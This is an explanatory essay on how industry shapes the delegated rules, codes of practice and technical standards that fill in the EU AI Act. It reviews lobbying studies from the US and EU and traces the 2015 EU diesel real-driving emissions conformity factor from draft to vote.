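# Industry influence over delegated rulemaking and technical standards for frontier AI

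## How the details of AI law are settled after the law is passed

In delegated rulemaking, people outside the legislature, such as officials, expert drafters and members of standards committees, write the details of a law after it is passed. Modern regulation depends on this. A parliament can require lifts to be safe, for example, and leave others to work out how thick the cable has to be. Laws on artificial intelligence follow the same pattern. The companies bound by the rules usually take part in the later work, because they know the technology and have a great deal at stake. Economists and political scientists have long disagreed about how much regulated companies shape the result.

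The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is the fullest example in AI of a law whose details are settled after it is passed. One part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models, though the Act does not use that term. Its nearest equivalent is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model for short, which is subject to extra safety duties because of its capabilities. A model's provider is the company that develops it and places it on the market.

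### One duty and what it leaves open

Under Article 55, the provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models), and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The article contains little else, and the four duties take up fewer than fifteen lines in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

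Suppose a provider wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Article 55 does not specify how many attempts the testers should make, whether they should use a version of the model without its safeguards, or what result would require the provider to hold the model back. It refers to "standardised protocols" without naming any. The definition of systemic risk, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, is also broad. It covers risks that are specific to the most powerful general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and significantly affect the EU market, whether through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

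The provider runs its own evaluation, and Article 55 of the AI Act does not require it to bring in an outside tester. The Commission can investigate afterwards. Its enforcement powers over providers of the most advanced models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a notice on the Act's official help site.

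The legislature left these gaps on purpose. Article 56 leaves even "the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks", and the procedures for assessing and managing them, to a later document, the code of practice. There are decent reasons for this. Tests for AI models go out of date within months, amending an EU law takes years, and a company may know a cheaper way to reach the same safety than any legislator would think of. But how strict the duty is depends largely on which tests and thresholds are chosen, and elected politicians do not choose them.

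### The instruments that fill the gap

The Commission can use a delegated act to amend or supplement non-essential parts of the Act. According to the official consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, it may amend the annexes that list the technical documentation providers must keep. It may also prescribe how providers measure certain items in that documentation, such as the computing power used in training. A separate provision lets the Commission change the training compute threshold above which the Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, which changes which companies have extra duties.

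An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying the law as it stands. The Commission writes far more implementing acts than delegated acts (1,494 compared with 137 in 2016). A Portuguese government list of implementing acts under the AI Act, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, includes the procedures by which the Commission will assess general-purpose AI models and fine their providers. Common specifications are implementing acts in which the Commission sets technical rules itself because suitable harmonised standards are missing.

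People outside the Commission draft codes of practice and harmonised standards. A code of practice is a voluntary document that companies can use to show they meet their legal duties. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

| Instrument | Who drafts | Who votes | Who can block | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
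| Delegated act | Commission, after consulting member states' experts | Nobody has to vote in favour | Parliament or Council, within three months (extendable by three) | Binding; changes or adds to the law |
| Implementing act | Commission | Committee of member states, by qualified majority | A qualified majority against; sometimes the mere lack of one in favour | Binding; sets how the law applies |
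| Code of practice | People the AI Office invites; independent experts for the first AI code | Nobody | Commission, by finding the code inadequate; a provider can decline to sign | Voluntary; helps to show compliance |
| Harmonised standard | Experts in a European standards body | National standards bodies | Commission, by declining to cite it; Parliament or a member state can object | Voluntary; presumption of conformity once cited |
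| Common specifications | Commission | Same committee as for implementing acts | Same as for implementing acts | Presumption of conformity; a provider that departs from them must justify an equivalent solution |

The European Commission also issues guidelines on how it interprets the Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so companies have good reason to care about their wording.

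### How member states vote on an implementing act

Comitology is the system of member-state committees that vote on the Commission's draft implementing acts. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets its rules. The AI Act uses the examination procedure, the stricter of the two procedures in that regulation.

The Commission first writes a draft. A review by the European Commission (2016) described a new practice of publishing drafts for four weeks so that companies and others could comment before any vote. The draft then goes to a committee of member-state representatives, normally at least 14 days before they meet. A Commission official chairs the meeting but has no vote. Until the committee gives its opinion, any member may suggest amendments and the chair may present a new version, so the text can change between the public comment period and the vote.

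A positive opinion requires a qualified majority, which is 55% of member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. After a positive opinion, the Commission must adopt the act. A negative opinion requires the same majority against the draft and stops the Commission from adopting it. The chair may then submit an amended version within two months or take the draft to an appeal committee within one month.

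Many votes could fall between those two outcomes, because an abstention counts towards neither majority and Germany, France and Italy need only one more country to prevent either. The committee then delivers "no opinion", and the Commission may generally adopt the draft anyway. It may not do so if a simple majority of member states opposes the draft, if the underlying law forbids adoption without an opinion, or if the draft concerns certain sensitive subjects, including taxation, financial services and the protection of human health or safety. Rules on testing systemic-risk models might well count as health or safety rules, given how the Act defines systemic risk. If so, a handful of large states could hold up a draft by abstaining.

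The appeal committee also consists of member-state representatives under a Commission chair. It votes by the same majority and has two months from the referral to give an opinion. A qualified majority against the draft blocks it, but if the appeal committee reaches no opinion either, the Commission may adopt the draft. In 2018, according to Commission figures summarised by Parltrack, a website that follows EU procedures, the appeal committee discussed 12 drafts on health and consumer policy and gave no opinion on any of them. The Commission adopted 11. Votes on genetically modified food and feed also ended without an opinion for years.

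Parliament has less power over implementing acts than over delegated acts. Parliament or the Council may object that a draft exceeds the powers the law granted. The Commission must then review the draft and report back, but it may keep the text unchanged. In 2018, Parliament passed nine resolutions raising this objection and the Council passed none.

The procedure leaves an incomplete record for anyone trying to trace a change to a company. Under the 2011 regulation of the European Parliament and Council, the Commission keeps a register of agendas, drafts, voting results, summary records and the authorities that sent representatives, and must publish references to those documents. The register does not cover what companies tell national ministries before a vote.

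### Codes of practice and harmonised standards

Article 56 gives providers a somewhat stronger position in drafting a code than anyone else outside government. The AI Office may invite all providers of general-purpose AI models "to participate in the drawing-up", while civil society groups, academics, other companies and independent experts "may support the process". The AI Office had independent experts draft the first code on these models, which appeared in July 2025.

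Harmonised standards go through a longer process, which starts when the Commission sends a request to one or more of the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. For AI, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee called JTC 21, which experts join through their national standards bodies. The Commission says its officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and do not draft. Once a standard is ready, the Commission reviews it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private bodies write them.

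Once a standard is cited, it carries a presumption of conformity, meaning the law presumes that a company following it meets the matching legal duty. The European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts the company's compliance must disprove it. A code of practice does not carry this presumption. A provider can use its adherence to the code as evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find that evidence insufficient. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

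The original AI Act allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. It was unclear what this meant, but it could have made the code the standard for judging companies that never signed it. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed this power. According to a recital, codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity, so a formal act was not strictly necessary. The Commission now decides whether a code is adequate after taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, on which every member state has a seat. Member states therefore advise on a code, but no committee can vote it down.

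If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may still issue common rules for general-purpose AI models by implementing act, through the committee procedure. This gives the Commission leverage, because both the providers negotiating over a code and its drafters know that binding rules are a possible alternative.

The code is meant to be a stopgap that providers may rely on "until a harmonised standard is published". But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested any standard for general-purpose AI models. It had requested standards only for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as safety components in regulated products. Without a request, the Commission also cannot write common specifications, because Article 41 allows them only after it has asked the standards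 bodies for a standard and the request has failed in some way. The code therefore remains the most detailed account of what Article 55 requires, and the European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed it, so its wording matters much more than its legal status would suggest.

Delays in settling the details can also delay the law itself. The European Parliament and Council postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, citing late standards among the reasons. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for those tied to EU product safety laws. The duties on systemic-risk models were not postponed. They had applied since August 2025, with the code already in place.

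### Participation, influence and capture

A company participates in rulemaking when it answers a consultation, meets an official or sends an engineer to a standards committee, and attendance lists and registers can show that it did. Influence is harder to establish, because a company has influenced a rule only if the final text differs from what the drafters would have written without it, which nobody can observe. Researchers often use preference attainment instead, a measure of how close a final rule comes to what a given group asked for. Large studies of lobbying rely on measures of this kind. But a company can score well simply because the drafters already agreed with it or because a powerful government wanted the same thing.

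Regulatory capture occurs when an industry acts to steer regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, makes the classic argument that capture should be expected. Stigler noted that the state can do things for an industry that the industry cannot do for itself, such as keeping out new competitors, hampering substitutes or fixing prices. A favourable rule is worth a lot to each of a few firms, so they organise to get it. The cost is spread across millions of people, who each lose too little to make studying the rule worthwhile. Politicians need votes and money, and the firms can supply both. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit.

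Stigler had licensing laws and lorry weight limits in mind, but his reasoning applies more strongly to a technical annex, because very few voters will read a draft on evaluation protocols, even if many have a view on whether AI should be safe.

Another explanation for industry influence involves neither votes nor money. Officials have to write rules about things they do not fully understand, so they give companies access in exchange for expertise. The political scientist Pieter Bouwen developed this argument for the EU in *Corporate lobbying in the European Union* (2002). He argued that the Commission needs technical expertise most, since it drafts in detail with a fairly small staff. Even when both sides are honest, this exchange can skew the rules, because companies choose which facts to supply. The imbalance is extreme with frontier models, as the developers hold most of the test results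 and the unreleased models.

The AI Act contains some remedies for this. It sets up a scientific panel whose experts must be independent of any AI provider and must publicly declare their interests. The Digital Omnibus added a clause entitling the AI Office to "adequate resources". The European Parliament and Council wrote that these should include enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise, but they put this in a recital, which is not legally binding.

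Because capture is easy to allege, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a standard of proof in their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture should first give a defensible account of the public interest in the matter, one that others could challenge with evidence. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, they should give evidence that the industry acted to bring about this move and that its action plausibly caused it.

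In an invented example, a draft rule gives providers two days to report a serious incident, and the final rule gives them fifteen. A critic of the change needs a reason other than strictness why two days would serve the public better, perhaps that other companies could patch the same flaw in time. The critic also has to show that providers asked for the longer deadline before the text changed. Even then, the case is incomplete if the Commission's lawyers had independently advised that the Act could not support a two-day limit, or if several governments had asked for the same change.

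Most accusations fail the third condition, partly because the evidence tends to be private. The condition also misses what James Kwak, in the same volume, called "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share an industry's assumptions through long contact and shared background. This can happen without any particular meeting or letter causing it. Carpenter and Moss also separated strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, from weak capture, where the rule still does some good but less than it should. The distinction is useful for AI safety rules because a diluted testing requirement may still be much better than none.

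A common reply to allegations of regulatory capture is that regulators need industry's knowledge. A first draft may require a test that does not work or a document that no one could produce, and a change that companies requested may simply correct the mistake. This is often true, so a rule's movement towards industry's position is weak evidence of capture on its own. The defence is stronger when the company gave drafters evidence that outsiders could check than when it only asserted that the requirement was unworkable.

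Large firms sometimes want strict rules. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained that a firm can gain from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its competitors' costs more. Suppose a safety evaluation costs €10 million. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns €10 billion a year, and 20% for one that earns €50 million. A strict rule therefore doesn't prove that industry lost, and a large developer that supports regulation may be seeking an advantage over smaller competitors rather than acting in the public interest.

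It is less clear how well this applies to frontier models. The AI Act's extra duties apply only to models in the systemic-risk class, so most small developers are exempt from them. The rivals with the most to fear are companies just behind the leaders, including those that release their models openly and cannot easily control what happens to them afterward. Providers may therefore want quite different things from the same draft, and the useful evidence is what each company asked for in each clause.

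## What large studies find about business influence on rulemaking

Political scientists have compared what thousands of companies and campaign groups asked for with the rules that followed. Business has tended to get more of what it wanted from US agencies than other groups have, but it has often lost in EU legislation. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers measured success from different starting points.

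### Comments on draft rules in the United States

Before making a rule, a US federal agency must normally publish a draft and invite anyone to comment. The agency must consider the comments or risk a court overturning the rule, but it doesn't have to change the draft. The draft, the comments and the final rule are public, so researchers can compare them.

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business comments influenced the content of final rules but other comments did not. Business had more influence where it sent a larger share of the comments.

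That is fewer than 60 comments per rule, so most of these rules were probably obscure. By comparison, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, received 11,000 on a single rule about debit card fees. The study also has a weakness common to nearly all of this research. Lobbyists aren't assigned to rules at random, so a company's letter may have changed an official's mind, or it may have pointed out a problem that the official was about to fix anyway.

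Later work supports a business advantage, within limits. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that the White House budget office reviewed. Rules were more likely to change during the review when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. However, the changes were not necessarily the ones lobbyists wanted.

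In a survey of the field, *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, Yackee (2018) also warns against treating a business advantage as capture. Yackee describes an earlier study of 36 Department of Transportation rules, in which businesses took part heavily and seemed to influence some rules without dominating them. State and local officials also commented, which may have kept the agency from relying on industry for its information.

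Success rates also depend on what people ask for. *When Will They Listen?*, a paper from George Mason University's Mercatus Center, covers rules with large economic effects. Agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They agreed to more than half of the requests to clarify wording, but to a significantly lower share of requests for changes of substance. A high success rate may therefore include many minor wording changes. But a clarification can also change a rule's substance. For example, a request to "clarify" that a testing duty does not cover minor updates to a model could exempt much of what a company releases.

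Carpenter and co-authors (2022) collected over 260,000 comments on the rules implementing the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, and identified more than 6,000 organisations that had lobbied. Wealthier organisations were more likely to participate, and were more successful when they did. But Steven Rashin's 2020 study of thousands of comments on Securities and Exchange Commission rules found no correlation between an organisation's resources and its ability to secure changes.

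Groups with less money can try to make up for it with numbers or allies. *Policy Influence*, a study by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, offers little evidence that mass pressure campaigns directly make lobbying more successful. Coalitions did better when they got more members of Congress involved, but legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions. The choice of allies may matter more than numbers. In *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, a Niskanen Center interview programme, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar reports that agencies respond especially to coalitions of very different kinds of organisations.

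### Meetings before the draft

Comments arrive after an agency has written its draft. In *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, Libgober (2020) tried to measure what companies gain by talking to officials before that. The Federal Reserve had published unusually full logs of its staff's meetings on the Dodd-Frank rules, and Libgober collected 904 of them, along with 7,709 comments. The logs list who attended but are vague about what the companies wanted, so Libgober used share prices to work out which companies had benefited.

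A company's share price should rise soon after a rule is announced if the rule is more favorable to the company than investors expected. Libgober identified the minute when each of 52 proposed rules and 37 final rules was released, then tracked share prices for the next three hours. Because some shares normally fluctuate more than others, Libgober divided each price change by the share's usual volatility over the same length of time. Libgober then compared each company that lobbied with the most similar competitor that had not, matching them on market value, political spending, the number of lawyers among their managers and directors, and the number of analysts following them.

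Half an hour after the Federal Reserve announced a proposed rule, shares in companies that had met its staff during drafting were up by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much a price normally varies. Shares in their closest competitors were up by only a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. Libgober estimated that the difference was worth $1.5 billion to $5 billion to the companies that had the meetings. Companies that commented on the draft showed no such advantage, as their shares moved almost identically to their closest competitors' when the final rules came out.

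Libgober also read 215 comment letters from listed companies and checked the outcome of the first three requests in each. About three quarters of the letters won at least a partial concession, though only 5% got all three requests in full. Shares of companies that won something rose slightly on average in the next hour, and shares of those that won nothing fell.

The debit card rule suggests why early access is worth more. Congress had told the Federal Reserve to make sure that the fees banks earn on debit card payments were reasonable, which left many options open. During drafting, the staff settled on a price cap of 12 cents per transaction. Some of the Federal Reserve's governors questioned whether it should set prices at all, banks protested, and a repeal bill nearly passed the Senate. The final rule kept a cap but raised it to about 21 cents. Both numbers came from a survey of 131 banks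 that the staff had run before publishing the draft. The median bank's cost was 12 cents, and 80% of banks had costs of 21 cents or less. By the time the public could comment, only the amount of the cap was still negotiable. In a rule on frontier models, the equivalent early decision might be whether developers test their own models or outsiders do it.

Libgober is cautious about cause and effect because companies choose whether to ask for a meeting, and those that do may differ from their competitors in ways that the matching missed. Investors may also have been too pessimistic about the companies most exposed to a rule. The estimate could also be too low, since a competitor that did not seek a meeting still benefits from a concession that another company won. The study covers only listed companies and about a third of the rules the Federal Reserve published. A higher share price shows that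 shareholders gained, but it does not show whether the public lost.

Price gaps can also be due to chance. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Can the financial benefit of lobbying be quantified?* describes earlier research on the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading on their own account. The 30 firms whose comments appeared in the final rule outperformed other banks by 8.2% in the first hour of trading, but the difference was not statistically significant.

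### A worked example of preference attainment

Charities have no share price, so comparing their influence with that of companies requires another measure. Studies of preference attainment place what each group wanted and the rule on one scale, then measure the distances between them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scale runs from 0 (no duty to test AI models, which is the status quo) to 10 (the strictest testing anyone has proposed). Officials publish a draft at 7 and a final rule at 5. A firm wants 2 and a charity wants 9. A group's gain is its distance from the starting point minus its distance from the final rule.

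| Measure | Firm (wants 2) | Charity (wants 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the final rule | 3 | 4 |
| Gain compared with the draft | 5 − 3 = +2 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Gain compared with the status quo | 2 − 3 = −1 | 9 − 4 = +5 |

Whether the firm or the charity won depends on whether the final rule is compared with the draft or with the situation before the rulemaking. The final rule was closer to the firm's position than to the charity's, and it suited the firm better than the draft had, though the firm would have preferred no rule at all. The charity got less than the draft had offered, but still far more than it had before the rulemaking.

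Suppose the firm still wants 2 but exaggerates in its letter and asks for 0. Its measured distance from the final rule becomes 5, so the charity, at 4, appears to have done better. Compared with the status quo, the firm's measured loss grows from 1 to 5, although neither the rule nor what the firm wants has changed. A researcher who treats opening demands as real preferences will therefore underestimate the success of groups that exaggerate.

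The measure also credits groups with changes that would have happened anyway. If the officials would have settled on 5 whatever the firm wrote, the firm still scores +2 compared with the draft. The measure can miss real influence too. If several governments had wanted to cut the rule to 3 and the charity's evidence kept it at 5, the charity still scores −2, even though it made the rule two points stricter than it would otherwise have been.

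A score that starts from the draft does not capture lobbying that happened earlier. If the firm had persuaded officials in private meetings before the draft to go from 9 to 7, the score would miss those two points.

### Who wins in EU legislation

Klüver (2013), in *Lobbying in the European Union*, applied preference attainment to 56 policy issues and 2,696 interest groups. As Voltolini (2013) explains in *Book Review*, Klüver used Wordfish, a program that places texts on a scale according to how often they use particular words. Klüver compared the groups' submissions to the Commission's online consultations with the Commission's initial position and the final outcome, to see whether the outcome had moved towards or away from each group.

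Klüver found that a group's success depended on the combined resources of everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they had coordinated. The sides that did best could jointly offer the EU institutions more information, citizen support and economic power. Whether a group represented business or a cause had no independent effect. On this account, a large AI developer might win because charities and small firms happened to want the same thing, and lose when it stood alone.

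As Voltolini points out, the method misses groups that lobby without answering consultations. It also gives little sense of how the influence worked. Word counts can also miss important differences in legal meaning, since "Providers must use outside testers" and "providers need not use outside testers" contain nearly the same words.

Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, relied on interviews instead. They identified 112 disputed issues in 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. In 95 interviews, Commission officials placed each group's position, the final outcome and the policy that would have applied without a new law on a scale from 0 to 100. This produced 1,043 positions, 651 of them from business. The success score was calculated in the same way as the gain over the status quo in the invented example, so it could range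 from −100 to +100.

On car tyre noise, for example, tyre and car makers opposed any tightening of the limits (0 on the scale), while environmental groups wanted a maximum of 71 decibels for all car tyres (100). The final law set limits of 70 to 74 decibels depending on the tyre's width, which the official interviewed placed at about 75 on the scale.

Business scored −1.8 on average, while citizen groups, such as environmental and consumer organisations, scored +25.2. About 44% of business positions lost ground and 39% gained, compared with 12% that lost and 65% that gained among citizen groups. The difference remained after Dür and colleagues controlled for conflict, technical knowledge, media coverage and distance from the Commission's own position.

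Which side appears to have won depends on whether success is measured by distance from the final law or by improvement over having no new law. On a scale where no new law is 0, the median business group was at 27, the outcome at 50 and the median citizen group at 100. Business was 23 points from the outcome and citizen groups were 50 points away, so a researcher who measured only distance could argue that business had won. But compared with no new law, the outcome was only 4 points closer to the business position, while it was 50 points closer to the citizen groups' position.

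The scores rely heavily on the memory and judgement of Commission officials, who might have been biased towards groups that supported their proposals. Dür and colleagues checked 251 of the positions against written submissions and found close agreement, but this did not test where officials had placed the outcomes. In addition, 36% of business positions favoured no new law. A group with that position cannot score above zero, and if it was exaggerating, its loss looks larger than it was. The main finding held when Dür and colleagues excluded all such groups. They also note that they measured success, not influence, and that business may already have won or lost before the Commission published its proposal.

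In their later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen conclude only that business is no more influential than other interests, not that it is less successful.

### How business can win on rules and lose on laws

Part of the answer, as the table above shows, is that Yackee and Yackee looked at changes after an agency's draft, while Dür and colleagues compared the final law with having no new law. A company that gets a strict draft softened counts as a winner in the first study but may well count as a loser in the second.

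Business is also usually on the defensive in EU legislation. The Commission has an interest in producing laws and tends to propose them when it expects them to pass. Of the 125 proposals it made in 2008, only eight had lapsed or been withdrawn by the time Dür and colleagues wrote. Most of the proposals in their sample would have regulated markets more tightly, so a company that wanted no change was likely to lose something and could at best limit its losses.

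Business did much better when it faced less opposition. It scored −8.7 on average on issues where interest groups disagreed strongly and +9.6 where there was little conflict. It also did fairly well on the 39 issues where no citizen group lobbied, scoring +7.7. Haeder and Yackee's finding about rules on which only business lobbied is consistent with this.

The effect of publicity is harder to separate from that of conflict. In Dür and colleagues' statistical model, media coverage had no clear relationship with success. But they had mostly selected proposals that at least two of five major newspapers mentioned, so the study provides little evidence about proposals with no press coverage. Attention from politicians may matter more than media coverage. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006), a study of 40 US rules and 1,444 comments,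 found that attention from Congress limited interest groups' influence, while attention from the president did not.

In the EU, too, a stronger parliament seems to make it harder for business to succeed. Business scored −2.6 where the European Parliament had equal power with the Council, compared with +23.6 where Parliament had a weaker role, usually only a right to be consulted. In those weaker-role cases, business also did better than citizen groups.

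Rules on frontier models look more like the cases where business does well, because Parliament does not draft implementing acts, codes of practice or harmonised standards, and few charities can afford to follow a technical text through several versions. This comparison is an inference, since none of the 70 proposals was an implementing act or a technical standard. The status quo also differs. A company that defeats a proposed law may escape the duty altogether, but a provider that defeats a draft code still has a duty under Article 55 of the AI Act, though a vaguer one. Some companies would welcome the vagueness, and others would rather know what the regulator expects.

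### Expert groups and standards committees

If early meetings matter as much as Libgober's results suggest, access to them matters too. The Commission takes outside advice in ordinary meetings and from expert groups, panels that help it prepare laws and implementing measures.

Kergueno (2025), in *New data, more corporate access?*, counted 5,813 lobby meetings with the European Commission between December 2024 and early April 2025. The count comes from the database of Transparency International EU, the campaign group Kergueno works for, which counts a meeting once for each organisation present. Only 16% of the meetings were with civil society, and three of the 20 organisations with the most meetings were NGOs. The Commission had published only 2,183 meetings over a similar period of its previous term, because about 1,100 of its managers did not have to report theirs then. Older research on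 access to the Commission therefore missed a large share of meetings.

Business has also had a strong presence in expert groups. *A Year of Broken Promises* (2013), a report by the Alliance for Lobbying Transparency and Ethics Regulation, examined newly created groups. In those run by the Commission's tax department, almost 80% of the members who represented outside interests represented corporate ones. The Alliance is a coalition of groups that was campaigning for reform, and its percentage leaves out government officials, who hold many of the seats. The share of seats also doesn't measure influence, since one well-prepared consumer advocate may achieve more than five company lawyers who disagree with one another.

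In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines that preceded the AI Act. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in 2019 that industry dominated the group and that it included only four ethicists. Metzinger had helped to draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. He said that other members pressed for softer language, and the published guidelines used the term "critical concerns" instead. This is only one participant's account, but it describes who asked for a change and how the text changed, which membership counts don't show.

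Standards bodies work differently, since companies mostly reach them through national organisations. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed firms in the United States and Europe about international standard-setting for their book *The New Global Rulers* (2011). They found that firms needed early news of what an international committee was planning and a national body that could speak for them effectively, as well as technical skill and economic weight. This favoured European firms in product standards, because a German company, for example, can go through one national body with a clear place in the international system, while American standard-setting is split among hundreds of competing organisations. US firms had the advantage in financial reporting, where the international body more closely resembled American institutions.

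The survey recorded managers' beliefs about their own influence, which may have been wrong. It also compared firms with one another, so it is little evidence of whether standards served the public. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the largest AI developers will automatically control European standards. Most of them are American, and they have to work through national bodies in a system that European manufacturers have used for decades.

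### Early research on AI policy

Research on AI policy is at a much earlier stage. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about what regulatory capture would look like in this field and how companies might bring it about. The experts mostly worried that the United States would have no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasize some goals.

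Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, meaning that companies influence which problems policymakers think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned companies' influence over academic research, for example through funding, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. Seven mentioned the deference officials may show to prestigious companies, and seven mentioned influence through the media.

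These numbers measure how many experts raised each channel, not how well it works. Seventeen people chosen for their expertise are not a representative sample, and people who study AI policy may be especially alert to industry influence. The interviews are more useful for identifying which channels to study. Agenda-setting, the most common answer, happens before there is a draft to compare with the final rule, so a study based on preference attainment would probably miss it.

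More recent work has not closed that gap. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that large technology companies are likely to shape AI rules meant to restrain them, and that lawmakers should therefore rely more on general law. Dickinson draws on Stigler's theory and the history of earlier technologies but offers no statistical test. The mixed record in EU legislation is a reason not to treat this influence as inevitable. Kergueno's figures include 492 meetings on digital policy, a category that covers the AI Act among other laws, but they show only that the meetings took place.

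A proper statistical study would be difficult even with better records, because only a few companies develop frontier models and the rules that apply to them are few and recent. Dür and colleagues had 112 issues to compare. In the United States, some of the evidence is also disappearing. *Access Denied* (Minovi 2025), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, examined roughly 600 final rules issued by six science agencies in the first six months of the second Trump administration. The agencies skipped the public comment period for 182 of them, so researchers have no comments to compare with the final text.

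## Committee rulemaking in the EU: the car emissions test of 2015

The committee papers for one EU rule on diesel exhaust make it possible to trace a single number from draft to law, which cannot be done with large statistical studies. In October 2015, weeks after the Volkswagen emissions scandal broke, national officials on the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles voted on how far a car could exceed the legal limit in a new road test. The minutes, which the German parliament later published from copies in the German environment ministry's files, list what nearly every government asked for.

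### A limit that cars met only in the laboratory

The EU legislature itself set the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) in a 2007 regulation. New diesel cars could emit at most 80 milligrams per kilometre once the Euro 6 standard took effect, from 2014 for new models. Nitrogen dioxide above the EU's air quality limits contributed to about 72,000 premature deaths in 2012, according to evidence gathered by the European Parliament's inquiry into the emissions scandal.

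The regulation required cars to comply "in normal use", but the only official test ran them on rollers in a laboratory, at low speeds and with a light load on the engine. From 2007 the Commission's research centre used portable instruments to measure emissions from cars on the road. Diesel cars emitted two to four times the limit on average, and up to 14 times the limit over parts of a trip. The 2007 regulation told the Commission to adapt the test if it no longer reflected real driving, with the committee voting on the details.

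A working group began in January 2011 and meant to have a road test ready for the 2014 start date, but the committee did not approve the basic procedure until May 2015, after Italy, Spain, France, Slovakia, Romania and Hungary had prevented a majority in March. At three working group meetings in 2016, 21 to 23 of the 43 to 47 participants came from carmakers and another 9 to 12 from other motor companies. One or two came from research institutes and civil society combined. Those meetings came after the vote, but the European Parliament's inquiry concluded that industry generally made up over half of the group. The Commission had not turned anyone away, but campaign groups lacked the staff to attend so many meetings, and most member states did not take part either.

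The inquiry blamed the delay partly on lobbying, and said industry representatives kept reopening questions the working group had already settled. Some witnesses instead blamed slow consensus-building and immature instruments. These accounts are hard to check, partly because the Commission did not keep complete minutes of the group's meetings.

### How large a margin the instruments needed

By autumn 2015 the main open question was the size of the "conformity factor", the number by which the legal limit of 80 mg/km is multiplied to set the limit on the road. A factor of 1 would hold a car to 80 mg/km, a factor of 1.5 would allow 120 mg/km, and a factor of 2.1 would allow 168 mg/km.

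A factor somewhat above 1 has a technical justification, because portable instruments are less accurate than a laboratory. Suppose a car emits exactly 80 mg/km and the instruments err upwards as often as downwards. With no margin, this car complies with the law but fails half its tests. If the regulator raises the pass mark to 105 mg/km, the car will nearly always pass, but so will many cars that emit 95. The carmaker could also keep compliant cars from failing by building them to emit less, such as 60 mg/km.

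European Commission officials set out this choice in a note dated 7 September 2015, *NTE emission limits for RDE legislation; state of play*. (NTE stands for "not to exceed" and RDE for "real driving emissions".) They called the chance of failing a compliant car the manufacturer's risk, and the chance of passing a non-compliant one the regulator's risk. They wrote that the limit needed no adjustment if the two risks were to stay about equal, and that a margin was necessary only if the manufacturer's risk should be minimised "for political reasons".

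They also estimated how large the margin could be. The permitted inaccuracy of the equipment might add about 6 mg/km, signals slightly misaligned in time 2 to 3, and drift in the analyser during the drive 5 to 15. Adding these up gave a "worst case" of 25 mg/km, and so a limit of 105 mg/km and a factor of about 1.3.

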